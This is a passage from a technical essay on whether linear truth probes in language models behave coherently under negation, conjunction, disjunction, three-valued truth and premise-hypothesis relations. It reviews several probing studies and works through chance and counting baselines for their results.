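| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

The chat and instruction-tuned versions of the three smaller models had the same results as the base versions. More capable models did better, and from Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards the four kinds of probe differed little. Bao and colleagues conclude that simple probes are enough to find a truth direction where a model has a distinct one, and that weaker models do not represent truth consistently across negation.

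An AUROC just above 0.5 is a low bar for success. If each topic's AUROC were independently and equally likely to fall above or below 0.5, a probe would pass at least four of six topics about 34 percent of the time. The counts for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B are therefore weak evidence on their own. The probability of passing all six topics by chance is only 1 in 64, as is the probability of failing all six. The failure of Llama-2-7B on every topic looks like a systematic reversal, and the success of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct is unlikely to be luck, although the count does not show how accurate its probes were.

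The choice of layer also confounds the comparison between models. Bao and colleagues read each model at one layer, which they chose by comparing the distance between true and false sentences with the spread within each group. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P about equally strong in the instruction-trained version. One would expect a mixed result there, and probes at a later layer might have passed on more topics. In Llama-2-7B, only the Spanish translations had a clear best layer, and true and false sentences on the other topics were barely separated at any layer, which suggests a real difference between models. But without results at every layer, it is hard to know how much of the improvement comes from greater capability and how much from reading the larger models at a more favourable layer.

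Bao and colleagues also tested whether probes would find a truth direction in an untrained model. They replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained the same four kinds of probe on sentences about the classes of animals, such as "The giant anteater is a fish". The AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for every probe when the model had its trained weights. The test set contained only about 50 sentences, so 0.58 is within the range expected by chance. The pattern the probes detect therefore comes from the model's training, as it did in the small model of Ravfogel and colleagues.

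This control does not show that the pattern represents truth. A model with random weights has not learned to associate anteaters with mammals either, so a probe for close association would also fail on it.

### What a failure proves

The experiments vary different things, which makes it possible to separate some of the explanations.

| What changes | What stays the same | Result on negated sentences |
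|---|---|---|
| Layer (Poulis and colleagues) | Model, kind of probe, affirmative training data | Reversed in early layers, good in middle layers |
| Training data (Bürger and colleagues) | Model, layer | Poor after affirmative sentences alone, good after both polarities |
| Kind of probe (Bao and colleagues) | Model, layer, affirmative training data | Little difference in the stronger models |
| Model (Bao and colleagues) | Kinds of probe, affirmative training data | Better in more capable models, but the layer also changes |

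The first two rows show that a probe's failure on negation does not prove that the model lacks a representation of truth. At layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, a probe trained on affirmative sentences fails on negated ones, although a direction in the same activations separates true from false almost perfectly for both kinds. The probe missed this direction because truth and content were confounded in its training data. Changing the type of probe does not help if the training data stays the same.

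Bao and colleagues are right in one respect, because how badly a probe trained only on affirmative sentences fails on negated ones depends on the model's activations. If t_G is much longer than t_P, the probe will do well. The dispute is partly about what "consistent" should mean. LLaMA3-8B is consistent at layer 12 if the word means that some single direction separates true from false sentences of both kinds, but not if it means that the direction separating true from false affirmative sentences also works for negated ones.

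None of this fully explains the original failure. Levinstein and Herrmann probed within the last eight or so of LLaMA 30b's 60 layers, so their results can't be due to probing too early. Llama-3.1-8B may develop differently from LLaMA 30b, an older model. Levinstein and Herrmann also read the last word of each sentence rather than the full stop, although they found in initial tests that this made little difference. Results from three late layers don't show which explanation is right. The case that the model lacked a truth direction would be stronger if probes trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences still failed at every layer.

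Failing the negation test is much stronger evidence about a particular probe than passing it. A probe that gives high readings to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and does the same for most such pairs, is not measuring truth, although the model may still represent truth in some other way.

If a probe trained only on affirmative sentences also classifies negated sentences correctly, that is strong evidence that it isn't tracking content, association or likelihood, since a probe tracking any of these should label true negated sentences false and false ones true. This result is only weak evidence against properties that change with negation in the same way as truth, such as being widely believed.

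## Conjunction and disjunction as harder tests

A probe can pass the negation test if its readings reverse whenever "not" appears. Sentences with "and" and "or" are a harder test, because the right reading depends on two claims and on the word that joins them.

### What the last token has to reflect

Most experiments on compound sentences use the templates of Marks and Tegmark. Their conjunctions have the form "It is the case both that [statement 1] and that [statement 2]", and their disjunctions have "either" and "or" instead. Suppose a model processes "It is the case both that Paris is in France and that Rome is in Peru." For the activation at the full stop to reflect whether the whole sentence is true, the model has to

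- judge the first part, which it can do from "France" onwards,
- judge the second part, which it can do from "Peru" onwards,
- carry the judgement about Paris forward to the full stop,
- register whether the sentence uses "both … and" or "either … or",
- combine the two judgements accordingly.

If the model doesn't carry the judgement about Paris forward, the activation reflects only the claim about Rome. If it carries both judgements forward but never applies the connective, the activation reflects something like the number of true parts. A probe can still score well on the usual datasets in either case.

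Language models seem to use more layers to process compound sentences than atomic ones. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B, true and false conjunctions separate in later layers than true and false atomic sentences do. In most other studies, researchers read atomic and compound sentences at the same layer, so poor results on compounds could mean that the layer was too early.

### Results on "and" and "or"

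*Probing the Geometry of Truth* contains the most direct test. Bao and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on atomic sentences and their negations, then applied them unchanged to conjunctions and disjunctions of the atomic sentences. The compounds contained no facts missing from the training data, so they mainly tested whether the probes could handle the connectives. At layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, all four had an AUROC above 0.5 for both connectives on all six topics, which Bao and colleagues counted as success. Scores were clearly lower for "or" than for "and" on animal classes, chemical symbols and Spanish translations. Bao and colleagues suggest that disjunctions are harder for the model to interpret. Probes also passed on Mistral-7B, and among the Llama models they did better on the more capable ones.

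Bürger and colleagues fitted a truth direction to affirmative sentences about cities and found that it separated true from false compounds better once they added negated sentences to the training data. Adding compounds as well improved the separation only marginally. When they repeated their principal component analysis with compounds included, two components still accounted for most of the truth-related variation.

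One of their results suggests that the activations contain further information specific to compound sentences, although it accounts for little of the variation. They removed the general truth direction and the polarity-sensitive one from the training activations and fitted a new direction to what was left. When they fitted it to affirmative and negated sentences about cities, it did not generalize to other topics. When they added conjunctions to the training data, it generalized to conjunctions and disjunctions about other topics.

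Poulis and colleagues tested conjunctions but not disjunctions. Their probes, trained on atomic sentences about cities, generalized well to conjunctions about cities in all four models, two Llama and two Gemma.

Other researchers have had trouble with "or" too. A commenter on the forum post *How well do truth probes generalise* said that probes had never transferred well between Marks and Tegmark's disjunctions and the other datasets, and did not know why. By contrast, adding conjunctions to the training data seemed to improve probes.

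Another forum post, *CCS on compound sentences*, tests contrast-consistent search on two 70-billion-parameter models. It uses questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions, and asks the models whether the correct answer to a question would be both of two given answers, or either of them. The table shows average accuracies in percent. The last two columns give a ceiling (linear probes trained with labels on the same kind of sentence) and a floor (probes with random weights).

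| Model | Test sentences | CCS trained on single answers | CCS trained on the same kind | Trained with labels | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | Single answers | 75.9 | 75.9 | 97.9 | 60.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | "and" | 74.8 | 61.7 | 97.4 | 58.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | "or" | 63.8 | 61.5 | 97.2 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | Single answers | 75.9 | 75.9 | 97.7 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | "and" | 75.0 | 75.2 | 97.2 | 57.3 |
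| Llama 3 70B | "or" | 61.0 | 60.0 | 96.9 | 55.1 |

CCS probes trained on single answers did about as well on "and" sentences as on single answers, but were not far above the floor on "or" sentences. The probes trained with labels show that the activations contain plenty of information about whether the "or" sentences are true. But those probes were trained on labelled compounds, so we can infer little about coherence from their success.

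### How far a probe can get without logic

An AUROC of 0.5 is the right benchmark for a probe that guesses, but not for one that tracks something simpler than the truth of the whole sentence. To find better benchmarks, we need to know how often each part of a compound sentence is true.

Marks and Tegmark wanted half of their compound statements to be true and the two parts of each to be independent. If each part of a conjunction is true with probability q, the whole is true with probability q², so they set q to 1/√2, about 0.71. For disjunctions they set q to 1 − 1/√2, about 0.29.

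| Which parts are true | Conjunctions | Disjunctions |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 500 | 86 |
| Only the first | 207 | 207 |
| Only the second | 207 | 207 |
| Neither | 86 | 500 |

A probe that reads only the last part of the sentence would classify 793 of the 1,000 conjunctions correctly. Its only errors would be in the row "only the second", where it would classify false sentences as true. It would also get 793 of the 1,000 disjunctions right, with errors only in the row "only the first". Its AUROC would be 0.79 in both cases. For conjunctions, the last part of a true sentence is always true, while the last part of a false one is false 59 percent of the time and true 41 percent. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.59 + 0.41/2, which is 0.79.

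A probe that counts true parts does even better. Its AUROC is 1 on conjunctions and 1 on disjunctions, even though it treats "and" and "or" the same way. A true conjunction has two true parts and a false one has at most one, while a true disjunction has at least one and a false one has none, so within each set every true statement scores above every false one.

Bürger and colleagues drew the parts of their conjunctions the same way on all six topics, but drew those of most disjunctions differently. On five topics, both parts of a disjunction concern the same subject, which the second part calls "it". For example, one sentence places the city of Korla in either Azerbaijan or Russia. At most one part is true, and it is equally likely to come first or last. A probe that uses only the last part correctly classifies all of the false sentences but only half of the true ones, so its accuracy and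 AUROC are both 0.75. Only the disjunctions about general scientific facts have independent parts. Bao and colleagues also used these datasets, with small changes that don't affect the truth values, such as replacing "it" with the full subject. *Quantized but Deceptive?* (2025), a study of models whose weights are stored at lower precision, describes the same procedure for its conjunctions and disjunctions.

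| Dataset | AUROC, last part only | AUROC, number of true parts |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 0.79 | 1 |
| Disjunctions with independent parts | 0.79 | 1 |
| Disjunctions with at most one true part | 0.75 | 1 |

A probe that ignores half of the sentence can therefore score an AUROC above 0.5 on compounds. A score well above 0.79 would rule out a probe that uses only the last part, but no score on conjunctions alone or disjunctions alone can rule out a probe that counts the true parts. Poulis and colleagues' strong results on conjunctions have this limitation, as does any AUROC calculated separately for each connective.

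Another experiment by Poulis and colleagues fits the counting explanation quite well. They tested sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." Probes trained on sentences with two cities were almost perfect. With three cities, performance fell sharply, and with five the AUROC was about 0.8. They conclude that with two cities the model only checks whether both are in the country, and that it has difficulty when it has to count. But the same drop could occur if the activations contain a running total of true claims. With two cities, a higher total always favours "exactly 2". With three, "exactly 2" is false if only one city qualifies and also if all three do, so no linear probe could determine the answer from the total alone.

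### Why "or" might be harder

In everyday English, "A or B" sometimes means that exactly one of the two is true. *CCS on compound sentences* attributes its poor results to this ambiguity. That is possible, because TruthfulQA often lists several correct answers to the same question. But the ambiguity can't explain the weaker scores that Bao and colleagues report. On the three topics where "or" statements did clearly worse, the two parts are never both true, so the inclusive and exclusive meanings give the same answer. The ambiguity also couldn't lower scores much on Marks and Tegmark's disjunctions. Only about 86 in 1,000 have two true parts, so a model that always took "or" in the exclusive sense would still judge about 91 percent of them correctly.

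Another possibility is that the probe treats "or" like "and". A probe that counts true parts and has a threshold between one and two would label every conjunction correctly, but it would label a disjunction false when only one part is true. Its accuracy would be 59 percent on disjunctions with independent parts and 50 percent on those with at most one true part. This resembles the results for CCS on Llama 3 70B, where accuracy was 75 percent for "and" and about 60 percent for "or". A misplaced threshold can't lower an AUROC, though, so the results of Bao and colleagues need some other explanation. The two parts of their disjunctions contradict each other, which may contribute, but disjunctions about cities and inventors have the same form and did not show the same clear gap.

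### One true part and one false part

To tell logic from counting, researchers can join a true sentence and a false one, once with "and" and once with "or":

- Paris is in France and Rome is in Peru. (false)
- Paris is in France or Rome is in Peru. (true)

An "and" sentence and an "or" sentence that join the same true part and false part, in the same order, have opposite truth values. Any probe whose score depends only on the parts and their order gives both sentences the same score, so it classifies exactly one of them correctly, whatever its threshold. Its accuracy over such pairs is therefore exactly 50 percent. Its AUROC for separating the "or" sentences from the "and" sentences is exactly 0.5, because the two groups have identical scores. This applies to probes that count true parts, score only the last part, or average the likelihoods of the parts.

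The test needs no labels. Researchers can choose pairs of atomic sentences for which the probe gives different readings, then check whether its readings for their conjunctions and disjunctions follow from the readings for the atomic sentences. Burns and colleagues use the same kind of pair to tell the true cluster from the false one, also without labels.

A probe that only detected the word "or" would classify every mixed pair correctly, so the next table also includes pairs whose parts are both true or both false. It shows how four simple rules classify each kind of compound, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

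| Parts (first, second) | Connective | Correct | Last part is true | Both parts true | At least one part true | Contains "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | and | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| true, false | and | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| false, true | and | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| false, false | and | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| true, true | or | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| true, false | or | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
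| false, true | or | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| false, false | or | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each rule is right in six of the eight rows. The middle two rules are the counting rule with a high and a low threshold. If researchers can use the high threshold for "and" and the low one for "or", counting gets every row right. Calculating a separate AUROC for each connective has the same effect. Researchers must therefore use the same threshold for both connectives, and they should set it on atomic sentences, where the line between true and false is already fixed. "Paris is in France" contains one true claim and "Rome is in Peru" contains none, so a counting probe's threshold has to lie between zero and one, and the probe wrongly accepts "Paris is in France and Rome is in Peru".

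A common way of preparing the data can undo this precaution. Many researchers subtract a dataset's average activation from each activation in it, then use zero as the threshold. In Marks and Tegmark's data, a conjunction has 1.41 true parts on average and a disjunction has 0.59. After subtraction, a counting probe gives a conjunction 0.59 if both parts are true and −0.41 if only one is. It gives a disjunction 0.41 if one part is true and −0.59 if neither is. The counting probe therefore makes no errors, even though the threshold is nominally zero for both connectives. Marks and Tegmark say that they always centre their data, so high accuracy in a set-up like theirs would not exclude counting.

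A probe that only counts true parts can still get a high AUROC when conjunctions and disjunctions are tested together. On an equal mix of Marks and Tegmark's conjunctions and disjunctions, its AUROC is 0.91, because a true sentence never has fewer true parts than a false one, and they have the same number only about 17 percent of the time. The probe's weakness is visible only if researchers report results separately for sentences with one true and one false part.

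### Whether any study has run the test

None of the studies described here reports results for pairs of one true and one false sentence, joined with both "and" and "or" and classified at the same threshold as atomic sentences. The closest test is by Bürger and colleagues, who trained their classifier, including its threshold, only on affirmative and negated sentences, and then measured its accuracy on conjunctions and disjunctions. It was more accurate on both than an ordinary linear probe or a CCS probe. But they reported accuracy only for each dataset as a whole, not separately for compounds with exactly one true part.

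Overall accuracies can still give some evidence of whether a probe's readings depend on the connective. Suppose a probe ignores the connective and uses the same threshold throughout. In 1,000 of Marks and Tegmark's conjunctions and 1,000 of their disjunctions, 414 of each have exactly one true part. The probe can be right about these conjunctions or these disjunctions, but not both, so it makes at least 414 errors in 2,000 sentences and its average accuracy is at most 79 percent. The same limit applies to Bürger and colleagues' data on the other five topics, where 500 disjunctions in 1,000 have one true part. An average well above 79 percent would therefore suggest that the readings depend on the connective. It would not prove this, because the disjunctions on those five topics, unlike the conjunctions, have a single subject, and a probe might pick up on that difference.

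The CCS probes trained on single answers have an average accuracy over "and" and "or" of 69 percent on Llama 2 70B and 68 percent on Llama 3 70B. Both figures are below the average of at least 75 percent that a perfect counting probe with a well-placed threshold can reach whenever half of the sentences with each connective are true. These results therefore give no sign that the CCS probes respond to the difference between "and" and "or".

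The test would need little new data. For each topic, Bürger and colleagues' datasets contain 500 conjunctions and 500 disjunctions. Exactly one part is true in about 207 of the conjunctions and, for most topics, about 250 of the disjunctions. Reporting accuracy on just these sentences would be a useful first step. A full test would also require new sentences, so that each pair of parts appears with both connectives.

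### What a linear probe can do by itself

Success with "and" and "or" says less about the model than success with "not" does. No linear probe can work out the truth of a negated sentence from its content and its polarity, so the model must already have combined them. Conjunction and disjunction are easier. Let a and b be 1 if the first and second parts are true and 0 if they are false, and let c be 1 if the sentence contains "and" and 0 if it contains "or". If the activation contains these three numbers separately, a linear probe can calculate

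a + b − c

and classify the sentence as true if the result is above 0.5. For "and", the result is 1 if both parts are true, 0 if one is and −1 if neither is. For "or", it is 2, 1 and 0. All eight rows come out right, and so do atomic sentences, which score 1 or 0.

This is probably part of why probes trained with labels on compounds do so well, since training can give the connective whatever weight it needs. A probe trained only on atomic sentences doesn't learn a weight for the connective. Still, the words "both" and "either" are likely to shift the activation somewhat, and the shift could happen to have the right size and direction. If the shift has the wrong size, a probe that detects truth would fail the test because of the template. Bürger and colleagues' classifier had a similar problem with sentences about cities, where its direction was right but its threshold was slightly off.

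Researchers can remedy both problems by subtracting the probe's reading for "A and B" from its reading for "A or B" for each pair of parts. The reading used here is the weighted sum, before the probe converts it into a probability.

| True parts | Truth | Number of true parts | a + b − c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the model has combined the parts and the probe detects the result, switching "and" to "or" should change the probe's score only when one part is true and the other is false. A constant shift caused by the template would change the score difference equally in all three cases (both parts true, both false, or one of each), so it couldn't create or hide this pattern.

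*CCS on compound sentences* suggests using compounds in training, by adding terms to the CCS loss that push the reading for "A and B" towards the product of the readings for A and B, with a matching formula for "or". If all readings are 0 or 1, the product rule agrees with the truth tables. For readings in between, it assumes that A and B are independent, which answers to the same question usually aren't. The extra terms might rule out features such as "Banana", but a probe trained with them would no longer provide independent evidence of coherence, at least for the kinds of compound in its training data.

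### Operators inside operators

Coherence also covers compounds within compounds, and the formula a + b − c can misclassify these. Consider "Either Paris is in Japan and Rome is in Peru, or Tokyo is in Japan." One of its three parts is true and it contains "and" once, so the formula, extended to three parts, gives 1 − 1 = 0 and classifies this true sentence as false. None of the studies above tests probes on sentences like this. Some evidence from much smaller networks suggests that the way operators combine can be an obstacle.

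Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025), in *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained small networks to find truth values that make a formula of propositional logic true. Given "not a, and (b or c)", for example, a network could answer that a is false and b is true. The formulas had up to five variables and used "not", "and", "or", "if and only if" and exclusive "or". The training set contained 800,000 examples, and the largest networks had about 1.8 million parameters, compared with billions in a language model. Several network designs were tested, including Transformers, the type behind today's language models, and all of them gave correct answers for at least 87 percent of new formulas. A random complete assignment would make a formula true about half the time on average, so this result is less impressive than it sounds.

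Langedijk and colleagues then removed particular combinations of operators from the training data. For example, one set of networks was trained without any formula in which "not" applied to an "or". The training data still included "not" applied to other things and "or" in other positions, so a network that had learned what each word contributes should have been able to combine them. The networks handled most missing combinations, but when the missing combination was "not" applied to another operator, ordinary Transformers failed on even the simplest formulas containing it. Langedijk and colleagues conclude that these networks learn a separate version of negation for each operator it applies to. Designs with built-in information about the structure of the formula did better in two of three cases, but still performed noticeably worse on the missing combinations, even in simple formulas.

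These networks answered formal puzzles, whereas probes read the activations of models trained on ordinary text. A large language model has also been trained on far more combinations of "not", "and" and "or" than any of the networks. But phrases such as "it is not the case that either" are uncommon, and a model may process "Paris is not in France" and "Paris is in France or Rome is in Peru" correctly but fail on the negation of the second sentence. If a probe gives incoherent readings for a negated disjunction, the cause may therefore be how the model processes the construction rather than what the probe detects. For the same reason, a probe that is coherent on single negations and two-part compounds may not be coherent on longer ones, so researchers would have to test longer sentences before making claims about them.

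## Coherence in degrees of belief and between related sentences

Most experiments on "not", "and" and "or" reduce a probe's output to a classification or a ranking. Researchers who use the probabilities themselves can tell a slight inconsistency from a serious one. They can also test sentences that support or contradict each other but aren't built from the same simpler sentences, such as "New York is in the northern hemisphere" and "The shortest days in New York are in December".

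### Measuring the size of an inconsistency

Suppose a probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.8 and its negation 0.3. The two add up to 1.1 instead of 1. The nearest coherent pair is 0.75 and 0.25, so each probability must change by 0.05. One way to score incoherence is to square the changes, average the squares and take the square root, which here gives 0.05. The next table compares this probe with two others.

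| Probe | "Paris is in France" | "Paris is not in France" | Nearest coherent pair | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly inconsistent | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Ignores "not" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Gives every sentence 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

The score depends on the scale of the readings, and a probe's raw output has no natural scale, so an overconfident probe can look far more coherent than it is. If researchers multiply all the weights of the slightly inconsistent probe by ten, it classifies every sentence as before, but its readings become almost exactly 1 and 0 and its incoherence score falls to about 0.0001.

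To calibrate the probe, researchers run it on labelled sentences they have set aside and fit a function that converts raw scores to probabilities. If 70 percent of the sentences with a raw score near 1.5 are true, the function converts a score of 1.5 to a probability of about 0.7.

A probe's calibrated probabilities may still differ from the model's credences. Suppose the model is certain of 100 sentences, of which 80 are true, and the probe can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones. Training and calibration penalise the probe for confident errors. With the usual penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, a reading of 0.99 for all 100 sentences gives an average penalty of 0.93, and a reading of 0.8 gives 0.50. The probe will therefore output 0.8, although the model's credence is 1. The model wasn't penalised for its errors about these labels, so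 they didn't lower its confidence.

Errors in the probe can make a coherent model look incoherent. Suppose the model is certain that "Paris is in France" is true and that its negation is false. Suppose also that the probe correctly classifies 80 percent of such affirmative sentences and 70 percent of such negated ones. If researchers calibrate it separately on each kind, it will assign 0.8 to the sentence and 0.3 to its negation. The score of 0.05 then comes entirely from the probe.

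### A theory with three truth values

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* measures incoherence as a distance of this kind. The study covers 12 instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and uses statements about the locations of cities, the uses of drugs and the meanings of words. Its probe gives each statement three probabilities, for true, false and neither. The training examples for "neither" are statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

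Another probe reads conditionals of the form "Given x, P", such as "Given Rome is in Italy, Paris is in France". The study takes its standard of coherence from Cooper–Cantwell–Kleene (CCK) probability, which is named after three logicians. Kleene's tables extend "not", "and" and "or" to three truth values, while Cooper and Cantwell proposed this rule for conditionals:

| | P is true | P is neither | P is false |
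|---|---|---|---|
| x is true or neither | true | neither | false |
| x is false | neither | neither | neither |

Statements x and P can have nine combinations of truth values. The readings for x, P and the conditional are coherent if a single set of probabilities for those nine combinations could produce all of them. Writing T, F and N for the probabilities of true, false and neither, and C for the conditional, this is possible exactly when

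- T(C) ≤ T(P),
- F(C) ≤ F(P),
- F(x) ≤ N(C),
- N(C) ≤ N(P) + F(x).

In every combination of model and domain, at most 0.21 percent of the pairs had readings that satisfied all four coherence conditions exactly. But the distances to the nearest coherent readings were small, with a median across models of 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for drugs and 0.062 for words.

Both results are less informative than they look. The study tests only pairs in which the probe classified P as true and did not classify x as false. If F(x) is 0.01, the four conditions require T(C) to lie between T(P) − 0.01 and T(P). Two separately trained probes will rarely agree that closely, so we should expect failures of exact coherence even if the model's credences are perfectly coherent.

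The small distances are also easy to achieve. A probe that used only the last part of the sentence, and so gave "Given x, P" the same reading as P alone, would satisfy three of the conditions and miss the other, F(x) ≤ N(C), by at most 0.01. Small distances are easier still because the conditional probe was trained on 6,750 examples labelled according to the Cooper–Cantwell rule. Two probes that reproduced their labels perfectly would be exactly coherent, whatever property of the activations they used.

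In a further, harder check, the study used a third probe to estimate the probabilities of all nine combinations from sentences of the form "x and P". The estimates changed when the two statements swapped places, although their order makes no logical difference. A simpler type of probe, based on the difference between average activations, was less coherent.

The study's main measure, graded belief stability, is the share of statements x for which the probability of "Given x, P" stays above a threshold. The threshold is the lowest probability of truth among the statements the probe classifies as true. For the typical model, average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for drugs and 0.74 for words. Most of the paired statements concern unrelated facts and should barely change a belief, so the 12 percent shortfall for cities mostly reflects the influence of irrelevant statements.

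Stability was also somewhat related to the models' answers. The researchers matched statements that had similar probabilities but different stability, then repeatedly questioned each model's answers about them. In each domain, confidence changed more, on average, for the less stable statements in 10 of the 12 models. However, the estimates were imprecise, and the 95 percent confidence interval lay entirely above zero in only 11 of the 36 combinations of model and domain.

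### Statements that are neither true nor false

The third truth value changes what counts as incoherent. Suppose a probe gives a probability of truth of 0.05 to both "Dostab is a scencer" and "Dostab is not a scencer". By the two-valued rule the readings should add up to 1, and the incoherence score is 0.45, worse than for the probe that ignores "not". But both words are invented, and rejecting both sentences seems reasonable. With three values, the rule becomes

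T(A) + T(not A) = 1 − N(A).

If N(A) is 0.9, the two readings should add up to 0.1, as they do.

Some people would call "The city of Norminsk is not located in Jamoates" true because there is no such city. The datasets label it "neither". A probe could therefore fail a coherence test on such sentences because of a disagreement about the labels.

Language models may not represent all "neither" statements alike. *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of statement labelled "neither" across 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. Synthetic statements use invented names like "Norminsk", while fictional ones come from known stories, as in "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". Synthetic statements produced activations close to those for ordinary factual statements, and fictional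 ones produced activations further away.

Dies and colleagues then retrained their probe with one kind of statement relabelled as true and counted the true statements that it no longer classified as true, which they called retractions. In a parallel experiment without probes, they began the prompt with 100 synthetic or fictional statements and then asked the model whether a true statement was true, false or neither. The table gives retractions as percentages of all the true statements tested.

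| Domain | Probe, synthetic | Probe, fictional | Prompt, synthetic | Prompt, fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2.1 | 0.4 | 36.3 | 26.1 |
| Drugs | 4.5 | 0.6 | 27.1 | 24.6 |
| Words | 32.7 | 4.1 | 21.4 | 18.4 |

The model never changed in the probe experiments, so a retraction shows only that the boundary between the probe's categories moved. Relabelling random activations as true produced a retraction rate of 1.8 percent for cities, nearly as high as the rate for synthetic statements. The large figure for words may be partly due to the number of synthetic statements, which made up about 59 percent of the enlarged "true" category there, compared with 25 percent for drugs. Differing numbers can't explain the gap between synthetic and fictional statements about drugs, though, since the dataset has 1,000 of one and 804 of the other.

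The percentages for prompts understate the effect because a model can only retract a statement it had accepted. Of the true statements about cities that the models accepted without the added text, they retracted 59 percent after the synthetic statements and 43 percent after the fictional ones.

These findings count against applying a two-valued standard to sentences about unfamiliar names. They also cast some doubt on the three-valued standard as tested. The "neither" category in the study of belief stability contains only synthetic statements, so the probe may be detecting unfamiliar names and might not classify a statement about Bikini Bottom the same way. The safest test sentences are therefore clear-cut ones about familiar things, where both standards agree.

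### A premise before a hypothesis

Coherence also governs how one sentence should affect how true another is judged to be. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) placed one or more premises before a hypothesis and probed the hypothesis. For instance, the premise "December is during the winter for New York" supports the hypothesis that New York's shortest days are in December. The researchers affirmed or negated each sentence by adding that it was "correct" or "incorrect", which avoids the problems that "not" causes in sentences that take something for granted.

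They tested Llama2-7b, Llama2-13b and two versions of OLMo-7b on two datasets. EntailmentBank contains school science questions, whose answers a model may have learned in training. SNLI contains descriptions of pictures that the model isn't given, so the premise is its only real evidence about the hypothesis.

What should happen when the premise is called incorrect depends on how the model treats the text. If it takes the text at its word, a supporting premise that the text calls incorrect should not make the hypothesis more probable. If it relies on its own opinion of the premise, the word "correct" or "incorrect" should make no difference. Schouten and colleagues count either pattern as coherent. They measure departures from them in units of the premise effect, D, which is the reading after an affirmed premise minus the reading with no premise:

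- E1 and E2 are the size of the change caused by an irrelevant premise, divided by the size of D. The premise has scrambled letters for E1 and is unrelated to the hypothesis for E2.
- E3 is the change caused by a negated premise, divided by D, or 0 if the result is negative.
- E4 is the difference between the readings after a negated and an affirmed premise, divided by D, ignoring signs.

Suppose the hypothesis gets 0.5 alone, 0.8 after the affirmed premise, 0.6 after the negated one and 0.65 after an unrelated one. D is 0.3, so E2 is 0.5, E3 is about 0.33 and E4 is about 0.67. E3 and E4 always sum to at least 1, so they can't both be zero.

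The table shows results for Llama2-7b from linear probes trained with labels, each at its most accurate layer. The readings are averages over hypotheses that follow from the premise.

| Dataset | Premises in the training data? | No premise | Affirmed premise | Negated premise | E1 | E2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | No | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| EntailmentBank | Yes | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
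| SNLI | No | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 1.13 |
| SNLI | Yes | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

The first row contains the best evidence for coherence. Researchers trained this probe on hypotheses alone, so it could not have learned from training how premises affect them. Yet affirming a premise raised the average reading to 0.78 for hypotheses the premise entailed and lowered it to 0.24 for hypotheses the premise contradicted. A probe that detected only how plausible a hypothesis sounds would not respond this way.

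Negated premises produced worse results. On EntailmentBank, a supporting premise still raised the reading when the text called it incorrect, though less than when the text affirmed it. This could be a compromise between the text's claim and the model's own degree of belief in the premise. That explanation doesn't fit the SNLI result in the third row, where calling the premise incorrect raised the reading more than calling it correct.

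Irrelevant premises also had large effects. An E1 of 1.04 means that a string of scrambled letters typically moved the reading about as much as the real premise did. Including premises in the training data roughly halved E1, but partly because the scores are divided by the premise effect, which grew. Llama2-13b was not consistently more coherent than the smaller model.

Some of the incoherence probably comes from the language model. When Schouten and colleagues used the probabilities that Llama2-7b itself gave to the words "correct" and "incorrect" on EntailmentBank, E1 was 0.96 and E2 was 0.90, about as bad as for the probe in the first row. They conclude that coherence was limited and that current truth probes do not justify attributing beliefs to language models.

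### Moving the premise along the truth direction

In their other experiment, Schouten and colleagues changed the model's activations instead of the text. They gave Llama2-13b an affirmed premise followed by a hypothesis. In layers 8 to 14, they shifted the activations at the end of the premise along the probe's truth direction, from true towards false, and then used the same direction to probe the hypothesis.

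The readings fell by up to about ten percentage points for hypotheses that followed from the premise, and rose for hypotheses that contradicted it. The effect therefore depended on the logical relation between the two sentences, which suggests that the model uses the premise's position along this direction when it processes the hypothesis. If the shift had simply leaked from the premise into the later activations, all the readings should have fallen.

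The effect was modest and varied with the method used to find the direction. Ordinary linear probes trained with labels gave the smallest effect, although they were among the most accurate. The difference between the true and false averages gave a larger effect, as did a new variant of contrast-consistent search that looks for a direction along which the two activations in a pair mirror each other.

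### How much incoherence the argument can tolerate

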